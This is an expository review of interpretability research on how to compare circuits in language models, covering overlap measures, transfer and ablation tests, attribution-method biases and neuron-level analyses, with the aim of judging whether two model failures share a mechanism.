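Running a circuit alone requires a second, corrupted prompt with a different answer. In the Capital–Country task, the model has to complete "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania", and the corrupted prompt might name Brasilia instead of Tirana. The researchers run the model on the original prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from the corrupted one. They then measure by how much the logit of "Albania" exceeds that of "Brazil". Faithfulness puts this result on a scale that is comparable across tasks:

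faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′),

where m is the circuit's score, b the full model's score on the original prompts and b′ its score on the corrupted ones. For Capital–Country, b was 6.12 and b′ was −6.72. A circuit that scores 4.2 would therefore have a faithfulness of 10.92 / 12.84 = 0.85.

For each task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on the other eight tasks. They divided each result by the faithfulness of the tested task's own circuit, so a score of 1 means that the two circuits do equally well on that task. Three of the tasks are versions of Greater-Than, one about the years of an event, one about a range of prices and one about a rising sequence of numbers. Country–Capital reverses Capital–Country, and Hypernymy asks for the category of a thing, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other".

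| Tasks compared | Node overlap | Edge overlap | Faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of Greater-Than | At least 0.6 | About 0.4 | High in both directions |
| Capital–Country and Country–Capital | High | About 0.4 | High in both directions |
| Hypernymy and Capital–Country | 0.58 | Lower than for the pairs above | 0.61 for the Hypernymy circuit on Capital–Country, 0.20 the other way |
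| Most other pairs | At least 0.25 | Often 0.05–0.15 | Near zero |

All three measures agree for closely related tasks. They also mostly agree for unrelated tasks, if a node overlap of 0.25 is treated as the minimum here and not as a sign of similarity. Across all pairs, cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with node overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap, but much of this correlation comes from the easy cases, where the tasks are either closely related or unrelated.

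When circuits overlap only partly, node overlap and transfer between tasks can disagree. The price and sequence versions of Greater-Than have a node overlap of 0.64, only slightly more than the 0.58 of Hypernymy and Capital–Country, yet the two Greater-Than circuits work on each other's tasks and the other two mostly don't. The Jaccard index also gives each pair of circuits a single value, whereas transfer can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. Edge overlap separates Hypernymy from Capital–Country better than node overlap does, but it would not have predicted that the Hypernymy circuit could recover most of the model's performance on Capital–Country.

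The Hypernymy circuit was much larger than the others, which probably explains its success. A circuit of 300 edges that lies entirely inside one of 1,500 has an edge overlap of only 0.2 with it. Hanna and colleagues tried to account for differences in size by measuring the share of one circuit that the other contains. This measure reflected how much the Hypernymy circuit covers, but it overestimated the similarity of other pairs, including Hypernymy and Greater-Than.

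Circuit size also complicates the transfer test. The full model can perform all nine tasks, so a circuit that contains more of the model will tend to transfer better. The Hypernymy circuit was also moderately faithful on subject–verb agreement and on a test of gender stereotypes, which have little to do with categories. Transfer is therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism when the circuit is small. Even a small circuit, though, might contain a separate route for each task.

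Hanna and colleagues also calculated how likely each overlap was to arise by chance. If a model has N nodes and two random circuits contain n and K of them, the probability that they share exactly k is

P(k) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This formula assumes that every node is equally likely to be in a circuit. In practice, some parts of the model matter on many tasks, and the connection from the input to the first MLP block is often crucial. An overlap can therefore be far above chance merely because both circuits contain such general-purpose parts.

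Overlap did not reliably indicate faithfulness even when the researchers compared two circuits for the same task. The smallest automatically found IOI circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the earlier hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of zero, while the corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%. A single missing edge can matter more than all the edges that match. On subject–verb agreement, the circuit that failed completely was missing the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

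### String edits with overlapping circuits

The tasks in these studies differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say how similar their circuits should be. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, used simpler tasks whose relationships are known exactly. They trained a small transformer of about 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. Four of them would change "A B C D" as follows:

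| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Shift | B C D A |

Their circuits are also finer-grained than the GPT-2 circuits. Each node is one number in the output of an attention or MLP block, and a training procedure selects which numbers to keep. The others stay fixed at their average over the prompts for that operation.

Most pairs of circuits had a node overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. Reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, which seems reasonable because all three change the order of the symbols. But these three circuits did worse than the others on operations other than their own. The swap circuit, for instance, solved only 27% of the reverse problems, compared with 96% for the reverse circuit. By contrast, the circuit for repeating a string twice solved 90% of the copy problems.

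Part of the overlap is what one would expect from circuits of this size. Two random circuits that each keep a share p of the nodes have a Jaccard index of about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

The largest circuit, for prepend (which puts the second of two strings first), kept 39% of the nodes. Two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of 0.24, and smaller ones would overlap less, so the overlap between reverse, swap and shift is higher than randomly chosen nodes would produce. But the nodes were not spread evenly through the model. In the decoder, which writes the output, the copy circuit kept most of the attention to the input string and almost nothing else. If other circuits are concentrated in the same blocks, they will overlap more than random ones even if their operations share no step.

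The circuits for prepend and append, which joins two strings in their original order, also overlapped heavily. The model did worst on these two operations, with 84% accuracy on append and 83% on prepend. The overlap is weak evidence of a common fault in the shared nodes, because both circuits are relatively large and would probably overlap heavily whether or not the errors had a common cause.

Mondorf and colleagues also show that a transfer test can overstate how well a circuit transfers. They measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched those of the full model, with 1 as a perfect match. On swap, the copy circuit scored 0.64 averaged over all symbols, but only 0.01 on the symbols where the two operations have different correct outputs. The circuit was still copying, which is correct for every symbol between the first and the last. Tests of whether two failures share a mechanism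 have the same problem, because an intervention can look successful on outputs it did not change.

The score of 0.01 may exaggerate the difference between the mechanisms. When the researchers ran the copy circuit on swap problems, they kept the nodes outside it at their averages from copy problems. If some of those nodes normally indicate which operation to perform, they would have indicated copying. The circuit might then have failed because of those averages, even if some of its parts do the same job in swap. Mondorf and colleagues similarly note that the nodes excluded from a circuit affect its behaviour, and that setting them to zero instead of their average led to noticeably different circuits.

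Mondorf and colleagues also combined pairs of circuits by keeping every node in either one. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo, which writes the last symbol once more at the end, but the combined circuit solved 78% of the echo problems. This may mean that the model builds operations from reusable pieces, as the researchers propose. The result also shows again that a larger set of nodes can perform tasks it wasn't selected for.

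### Two behaviours from the same two neurons

In a small enough network, the overlap can be complete. *Multifunctionality in embodied agents* (Candadai and Izquierdo, 2018) simulates a circular agent that moves left and right and sees along seven rays. Seven sensory neurons pass what it sees to two interneurons, which control two motor neurons. The interneurons also influence themselves and each other, so their activity depends on what happened earlier as well as on the current input.

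An evolutionary algorithm found connection strengths that let an agent perform two tasks. In one, it had to catch falling circles and avoid falling lines. In the other, it had to balance a pole that stood on top of it. The best agent scored 95.8% on the first task and 95.4% on the second, with the same connections throughout and no signal for which task it was doing. Agents evolved only to balance the pole were no better than random agents at telling circles from lines, so learning one task does not automatically provide the ability to do the other.

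The Jaccard index for the two behaviours is 1 for both nodes and edges, but the activity of the two interneurons partly differed between the behaviours. If the input stays constant, their activity settles at a pair of values called an attractor. Candadai and Izquierdo calculated the attractors for the inputs that occur in each behaviour. Catching circles, avoiding lines and balancing the pole shared some attractors, but each also had its own. The same connections therefore led the network into different states depending on what the agent saw.

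This agent is very different from a language model, so it shows what is possible but not how often it happens in transformers. It also shows why network size matters. An agent needed at least two interneurons for either task alone, so an agent with only two had to use both for both tasks. Its circuits would have overlapped completely whether or not the behaviours worked in the same way, so the likelihood ratio for that overlap is 1. GPT-2 XL, by contrast, has so many heads that two similar tasks can rely on different ones.

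Comparing interneuron activity instead of circuit structure would not always have shown which task the agent was performing either. For part of the time, its interneurons had identical activity while it tracked a circle and while it balanced the pole. It kept the circle on an outer ray and the pole near the middle, and the difference came from how it had moved beforehand.

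## Ablating one task's circuit and testing all the others

Removing a circuit from a model and testing the model on the circuit's own task and others can show how much of the circuit consists of general-purpose parts. If performance drops as much on unrelated tasks as on the circuit's own, finding the same parts in two graphs is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

Li and Subramani ran this test on six tasks in five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. They ran it first with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, then with individual MLP neurons.

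### From single examples to a circuit for the task

Each prompt again has a corrupted partner.

| Task | What the model has to do | How the corrupted prompt differs | Accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | Other numbers | 100% |
| Boolean Logic | Evaluate an expression such as "true and (false or true)" | One element changes, which flips the answer | 72% |
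| IOI | Complete a sentence with the right one of two names | The two names trade places | 100% |
| CopyColors | Answer a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, given in a passage | The options are in another order | 100% |
| ARC Easy | Answer a multiple-choice science question | The options are in another order | 85% |
| ARC Challenge | Answer a harder multiple-choice science question | The options are in another order | 69% |

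Patching every part separately would take too long, so Li and Subramani estimate the effects with two faster methods. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) gives each part c the score

score(c) = (a(c, corrupted) − a(c, original)) · g(c),

where a is the part's activation and g is the gradient of the right answer's log-probability with respect to that activation, averaged over five points between the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation.

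In the main experiments, a *per-example circuit* is the 10% of components with the highest scores. Li and Subramani extract one for each of 1,000 examples of a task. The components that appear in at least half of these circuits form the *consensus circuit*, which represents the task as a whole. Llama 3.2 3B has 700 components, so each per-example circuit has 70. The model's consensus circuits under EAP-IG have about 55 to 62.

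The scores measure support for the right answer, even on examples that the model gets wrong. The circuits therefore describe how the model reaches correct answers, and give only indirect evidence about what to expect from graphs of failures.

### A control of the same size

Removing dozens of parts will harm a model whichever parts they are. Li and Subramani therefore compare each consensus circuit with a random set from outside it that is meant to have the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They measure accuracy on 200 new examples and define

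necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

This control shows whether the circuit matters more than other parts of the model, but not whether it matters for one task in particular. For that they use the specificity gap. If D(A, B) is the accuracy lost on task A after ablating the circuit of task B, then

gap(A) = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over all other tasks B.

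Suppose a model gets 95% of additions right. Ablating a random set of its parts lowers this to 85%, ablating the addition circuit lowers it to 25%, and ablating the circuits of three other tasks, one at a time, lowers it to 30%, 20% and 40%. The necessity of the addition circuit is (85 − 25) / 95 = 0.63. Ablating it lowers accuracy by 70 points, while ablating the others lowers it by 65, 75 and 55 points, or 65 on average. The circuit is clearly necessary but hardly specific, because the difference is only 5 points.

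A gap near zero can mean that the circuits perform the same function, but it also occurs when neither ablation lowers accuracy, or when both lower it almost as far as it can go.

### Results for components and neurons

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a per-example circuit that the consensus circuit covers (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
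| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap when parts keep their average activation instead of zero | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

At the component level, circuits were very similar both across examples of the same task and across different tasks, and the specificity gaps were small. RelP's 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gap was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

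MLP blocks probably explain much of this. They make up only 4% of the components in Llama 3.2 3B, but under EAP-IG the addition circuit contains all 28 of them. In the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the addition circuit consists of 23 of the 26 MLP blocks and no heads. A model without most of its MLP blocks is unlikely to do anything well, so ablating two such circuits would cause similar damage even if their heads had different functions. The random control can't correct for this, because too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit to form a comparable set. Circuit size seems to matter too. With per-example circuits of only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most of the models.

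Li and Subramani also divided each pair of circuits into the parts that both contain and the parts that only one contains. For this test they used only components present in every example's circuit. On five of the six tasks, ablating the shared parts did the most damage. Ablating the parts exclusive to one task generally harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the exception, as ablating its exclusive parts removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. It is the only task whose answer is a newly computed number instead of a name, an option letter or a truth value, which may be why it depends on parts that the other tasks need less.

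The neuron-level circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across examples, and almost none appeared in 85% of a task's examples. This may be partly because the top 10% of neurons is more than 20,000, many of which probably have little effect and enter the circuit more or less by chance. Still, two failures of the same kind could have neuron-level graphs with little in common.

The components that recur across examples may not be the ones that perform the task. Ablating the neurons common to most IOI examples left the model's accuracy on IOI unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct the residual stream from a few active features. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the correct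 name more than 100,000 times less probable. They conclude that the recurring features represent the prompt template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples. An analyst who looks for a common fault by keeping only what many failure graphs share could therefore discard the mechanism and be left with features of the template.

### Seventeen parts in every circuit

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. To see what the heads do, Li and Subramani recorded their attention from the last position of 16 prompts per task:

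- A head in layer 4 is an attention sink, with about eight times as much attention on the start marker as on the body of the prompt.
- A head in layer 9 divides its attention between the two, and in the multiple-choice tasks it favours the option labels.
- A head in layer 15 attends mostly to the words that matter for the task at hand. It directs 34% of its attention to the digits in additions, 47% to the truth values and operators in Boolean expressions, and 47% to the names in IOI.

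These look like general-purpose functions, although attention patterns alone don't show what a head contributes. Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, but they suggest that such blocks store knowledge or convert tokens into a form that later layers can use.

In this model, a task's circuit shares 26 to 34 components with another task's circuit on average, and the 17 components found in every circuit make up half to two thirds of these. A rough estimate from the reported averages is that excluding the 17 would lower the average Jaccard index from 0.42 to 0.27 for ARC Easy and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Addition. It would also leave the six tasks in the same order, from most to least similar to the others. Removing general-purpose components can therefore show how small the remaining overlap is without changing which tasks look most alike.

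Chance can also produce a high overlap if the circuits draw on a small pool of parts. In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits of any two tasks overlap by at least 0.62. These circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, and two random selections of 22 out of 26 MLP blocks would share 22 × 22 / 26 = 18.6 blocks on average. About 25.4 blocks would appear in at least one selection, giving an overlap of about 18.6 / 25.4 = 0.73. Overlaps of the size found between tasks are therefore unsurprising.

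Circuits for unrelated tasks do not always overlap so heavily. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared the circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five formal tasks tested whether the model gets the form of language right, for example by making a verb agree with its subject. Five functional tasks required abilities such as reasoning or knowledge of facts. Formal and functional circuits overlapped little, but so did the circuits of different formal tasks, which suggests that the models have no single set of parts for grammar.

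Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle use the smallest subgraphs that reproduce the model's behaviour as circuits, and they compare connections as well as components. Li and Subramani instead take a fixed share of the components, whether or not a task needs that many, which probably contributes to their higher overlap. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle also ran each circuit on the other tasks, and this test separated formal tasks from functional ones. Formal circuits performed other formal tasks better than functional tasks, and functional circuits did better on functional tasks. The similarity between formal tasks had not shown up in their circuit overlap, which was low.

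### One task, two attribution methods

Li and Subramani's two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, often produce different circuits for the same task. At the component level, these circuits have an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks average 0.56. Changing the method thus changed a circuit more than changing the task did.

One reason is that the methods tend to select different kinds of components. In the base Gemma model, MLP blocks make up 95% of the IOI circuit under EAP-IG but only 19% under RelP. In Llama 3.2 3B, the shares are closer, at 35% and 40%. A method that tends to select MLP blocks will produce similar-looking circuits for every task.

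Two attribution graphs from the same tool can therefore resemble each other because of the tool. With EAP-IG, the average overlap between two tasks is 0.56, and most pairs of tasks have little to do with each other, so an overlap of 0.56 between two failures is unremarkable. The overlap between two failures should be compared with the overlap between unrelated outputs of the same model, traced by the same method. For example, an overlap of 0.6 would be unusually low for two tasks in a Gemma model but well above average in Llama 3.2 3B, where the reported sizes imply an average of about 0.35.

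Repeating the comparison with a second method also helps. If two failures are more alike than unrelated outputs under both EAP-IG and RelP, the similarity is less likely to come from a bias in either method. But the methods are not fully independent, because both multiply a difference in activations by an estimate of its effect on the output. Results can also vary between repeated extractions with the same method.

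At the neuron level, the reversal mostly disappears. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlap by only 0.16, but circuits for different tasks overlap even less, averaging 0.12 or below in every model. The exception is the pair of ARC tasks, which come from the same benchmark and whose circuits overlap by 0.35 to 0.56.

### Two tasks with the same answer format

Some parts are common to several tasks but not all, because those tasks call for the same kind of answer. Under RelP, the component circuits for CopyColors and the two ARC tasks have overlaps between 0.46 and 0.86. Finding a colour in a passage and answering a science question require different knowledge, but both end with choosing an option letter.

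The corrupted prompts probably strengthen this similarity. In all three tasks, they contain the same question and options, but with the options in a different order. Anything the model computes from the question before it reaches the options is identical in both prompts, so it scores zero. The method therefore mainly finds the parts that connect the right option to its letter. A contrastive target can have the same effect on failure graphs. If an analyst always contrasts a wrong option letter with the right one, the graphs may mostly show how the model selects a letter, regardless of why it preferred the wrong option.

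Intervening on shared parts doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for attention heads in the small model Pythia-410M that respond to the balance of evidence. They first used artificial prompts with 200 symbols, each a B or a C, followed by a request for one of two answer words. There was no correct answer. They selected heads by how much each one carried the effect of the number of Bs on the model's preference between the two words.

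The second task used ordinary language. The model read 16 reports such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed" and had to say whether more of them supported one state than the other. It chose the right one of "yes" and "no" 77% of the time. The researchers then ablated eight heads at the last position of the prompt:

| Heads ablated | Accuracy lost on the reports |
|---|---|
| Selected on the symbol prompts, with "yes" and "no" as answers | 8.2 points |
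| Selected on prompts with reports | 15.2 points |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.8 points |

The heads from the symbol prompts clearly matter for the reports as well, and the random control rules out general damage as the whole explanation. But both tasks ask for an answer of "yes" or "no". The heads might weigh the evidence in both tasks, or they might only help turn a finished judgment into one of these words. Li and colleagues say that their results cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

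In another relevant test, they selected heads on symbol prompts with "various" and "successful" as the answer words, then ablated those heads on prompts with other answer words. This removed 77% of the symbol count's effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Heads selected for "cat" and "dog" removed 64%. The heads' influence therefore depends partly on the answer words, as one would expect if some of the heads help produce the answer. Testing the eight heads on yes/no questions that involve no weighing of evidence would help settle the issue.

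The same ambiguity could arise with failures. If a model wrongly says "yes" to two questions and ablating one head corrects both, the head may only push towards "yes". The errors behind the two answers could still be unrelated.

### General reuse as a real mechanism

Li and Subramani point out that treating parts that serve many tasks as a nuisance assumes that different tasks ought to have different circuits. Training may instead favour a few operations that a model can apply almost anywhere, such as retrieving a relevant item from the prompt. This could partly explain why models cope with unfamiliar tasks. The shared parts would then be a real mechanism worth studying.

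Reuse is plausible, and the head in layer 15 is a possible example, since it appears to find the important words in quite different prompts. The earlier experiment that made inhibition heads work on Colored Objects also supports reuse, because the intervention confirmed that the heads did the same job in both tasks. Without such a test, reuse is one of several possible explanations for why two circuits overlap.

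Even if the reuse is real, failures that involve the same general-purpose parts don't necessarily have the same fault. All 17 common components are in the circuit for ARC Challenge, which Llama 3.2 3B gets wrong 31% of the time. They are also in the circuits for Addition, IOI and CopyColors, which it gets right essentially every time, so they are not broken in general. One of them may handle certain inputs badly, or it may work properly on faulty information from elsewhere. Its presence in two failure graphs doesn't favour either explanation.

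Changing general-purpose parts to repair a failure is also risky, because it could affect many correct answers. Li and Subramani raise this concern about methods that edit a whole weight matrix to change one fact. They think it applies less directly to interventions that shift activations in one direction, because a direction is a finer unit than a component.

Their results may not hold for larger systems, because the models have at most 4 billion parameters and none of the tasks requires several steps or a long answer. A larger model might have enough capacity for circuits that are both stable across examples and distinct between tasks.

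### Are single neurons good units?

The contrast between components and neurons suggests looking for a unit in between. Features are the obvious candidate, but in Gemma 2 2B they behaved much like neurons:

| Unit | Average share of a per-example circuit that the consensus circuit covers | Specificity gap, as a share of the intact model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
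| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Most of the difference between features and neurons comes from Addition, where the share was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The test was preliminary, used one model, and did not include the cross-layer transcoder features of Anthropic's attribution graphs.

If features offer so little advantage, it may be simpler to build graphs from the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The traditional objection to using neurons is that they mix unrelated concepts, which many researchers attribute to superposition, where a network with more concepts than neurons stores several in each neuron.

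Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) disputes this explanation. The essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that most neurons have one main job with some related offshoots. One neuron in an image model is famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. He and his colleagues at the company Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which calls neurons sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

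Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture, since the neuron may play a different role in combination with others.

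Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has the same effect on unrelated inputs. It adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel.

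If a model wrongly answered "John" to two questions, this neuron might be prominent in both graphs. An analyst could correctly describe what it does but would still have to find out why it became active each time. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so one shared neuron may not have caused either answer. Even if every neuron is readable, two examples of the same task may still rely on mostly different ones.

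## Different graphs for the same computation

Two examples of one task can rely on mostly different neurons, so an analyst can also make the opposite error and conclude from different graphs that two failures have different mechanisms. The analyst would then search for two repairs when one would be enough. Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated how misleading such differences can be by keeping a task the same and changing only how common the words in the prompt were.

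### Copying rare and common words

In their task, a prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth. All the words in a prompt come from one frequency band, so they are about equally common in the model's training text. The four bands each have 703 lowercase words and the same mix of word lengths. A control condition samples from all four bands in proportion to how common the words are.

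The researchers used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public. The four larger models copied correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest copied correctly only 30% to 67% of the time, so its results are harder to interpret.

The researchers found circuits with ACDC, a program that starts with the whole model and tries to remove one connection at a time. It swaps the value the connection carries for the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated five. If this changes the model's output by less than a set threshold, the program removes the connection permanently. Using three separate sets of prompts per condition, they obtained 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 sets).

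| Model | Edge overlap, same band but different prompts | Edge overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In all five models, circuits from different bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band, by a statistically reliable margin. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words also had more edges. But these differences between bands are tiny next to the variation within a band. In the largest model, even two circuits for the same band had an overlap of only 0.385. Someone comparing only the graphs might still conclude that the models copy rare words by a partly different mechanism.

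### Do the differences affect what the circuits do?

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in three ways. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. Edges that perform a computation needed only for rare words should mostly raise accuracy on rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, adding a band's edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the others, a ratio of 97%. The ratio was lowest in Pythia-70M, at 81%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

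The paper defines the added edges as those found in only one condition, but its results suggest that the test added more. In every model, the gain on the band the edges came from equals the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuit. However, a separate analysis in the paper finds that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The researchers therefore probably added every edge in a band's circuit outside the common edges. If so, the test ran each band's whole circuit on the other bands. This is still a good test of whether the circuits are interchangeable, but it doesn't isolate the edges found in only one band.

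In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the circuits for rare words being larger. Such a gap can arise without any difference in mechanism, because a larger circuit can do better on every band and rare words can be harder for every circuit. Averaging over all pairings of circuit and band cancels both effects and leaves only the advantage of testing a circuit on its own band, which was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points.

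The difference was no longer significant when the researchers set activations in the rest of the model to zero or to their averages instead of taking them from the corrupted prompt. But the circuits also worked much less well under these conditions, which left less room for a difference to show. With averages, the gains in Pythia-1.4B were 14.1 points on the same band and 9.3 on the others, only 66% as much.

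The second test checked whether a core of edges could do the task for every band. The edges found in all five conditions were not enough, since in Pythia-1.4B they kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But edges found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M. If the model has several interchangeable routes, different circuits may include different ones, and keeping only the edges found in all five conditions would then discard all of these routes.

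The edges common to all conditions included the usual copying mechanism. Previous-token heads record which word came before each word, and induction heads use this record to find what followed the earlier occurrence of the current word. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction were in this shared part of the graph.

The third test was an interchange intervention. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with its value from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer. In models with more than 70M parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

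This result is weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages. They come from the layer where swapping worked best, layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the model has probably retrieved the answer, so the swap may only transfer that answer. Two different ways of finding the answer would pass the same test if both stored it in the same form.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

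A circuit's accuracy depends on how strictly the test excludes the rest of the model. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B but not the edge from A to head C. In an edge-level evaluation, B receives A's normal output and C receives the corrupted version. In a source-level evaluation, both receive the normal output, because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

Source-level evaluation therefore credits the circuit with connections it does not contain. For the edges common to all five conditions, source-level accuracy was 22 percentage points higher than edge-level accuracy in Pythia-70M. It was 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4B, where it was almost perfect despite an edge-level accuracy of about 12%.

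The transfer results above used the stricter, edge-level evaluation. With a source-level evaluation, a circuit from one failure might appear to reproduce another failure only because of connections that neither circuit contains. This evaluation can also hide differences between circuits by adding connections that they lack.

### A control with two known rules

Failing to find a functional difference is informative only if the tests could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first word of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule required the model to find the earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. The other required it to ignore the rest of the prompt and give a memorised answer.

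Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating most of the attention heads damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating most of the MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers established this before looking for circuits, so they knew independently that the rules relied on different parts of the model.

| | Two sets of prompts, same rule | Two different rules |
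|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Result of transfer | 99.9% of the circuit's accuracy kept | No benefit from the other rule's edges |

The tests thus detected a real difference, but this was an easy case because one rule depended on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms that shared many heads would be harder to tell apart. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the control doesn't show whether their tests would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model.

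The transfer test on the copying task had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A smaller advantage could easily have gone undetected.

ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so two frequency bands could use the same edge at different positions and the circuits would not show it. The circuits also don't distinguish between features inside a component. The main experiment covers one family of models and one simple task, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement. There, circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, but the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger.

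### One task, several families of prompts

Finding one circuit for a whole set of prompts can also hide real differences in how the model processes them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises standard methods for assuming that a task has a single mechanism without checking whether the model processes all the examples in the same way. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) instead traced a separate circuit for each prompt.

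They returned to IOI, the task of choosing between two names. They used 3,000 prompts, built from 15 wordings and two orders of the names, and traced every prompt that the model answered correctly. For each attention head on the path to the answer, they searched for a small set of signals that made the head attend where it did. A signal is a direction in the residual stream to which an earlier part of the model contributes.

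The circuits formed families, but the basis for them differed between models:

- In GPT-2 Small, there were two clear families, one for prompts in which the right name comes first and one for prompts in which it comes second.
- In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped mainly by wording, such as "working at" or "commuting to" a place.
- In Gemma 2 2B, neither the order nor the wording produced a clear division.

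The families were most distinct when the researchers compared the signals on each edge as well as the edges themselves. The circuits of both families included a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small that copies the chosen name to the output, but very different signals directed its attention. When the right name came second, the head used a signal from earlier heads that marked the name as the second item in a pair. When the right name came first, the head used more general information about parallel parts of the sentence.

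Conversely, different heads also carried nearly the same signal in the two families. In Pythia-160M, the circuits fell into separate groups, but most of the strong matches between two wordings involved the same heads carrying similar signals. The groups may therefore differ mostly in structure, like the circuits for rare and common words.

Franco and colleagues' evidence about function is indirect. Their method selects signals whose removal would reduce a head's attention, so the signals are causally relevant by construction. But the descriptions came from an automated procedure, and in GPT-2 Small only 63% of the signals had a description that passed a statistical check. Bayat Makou and colleagues also point out that the study did not test whether one family's circuit works on another family's prompts. If it did work, that would suggest that the families differ less than their circuits do.

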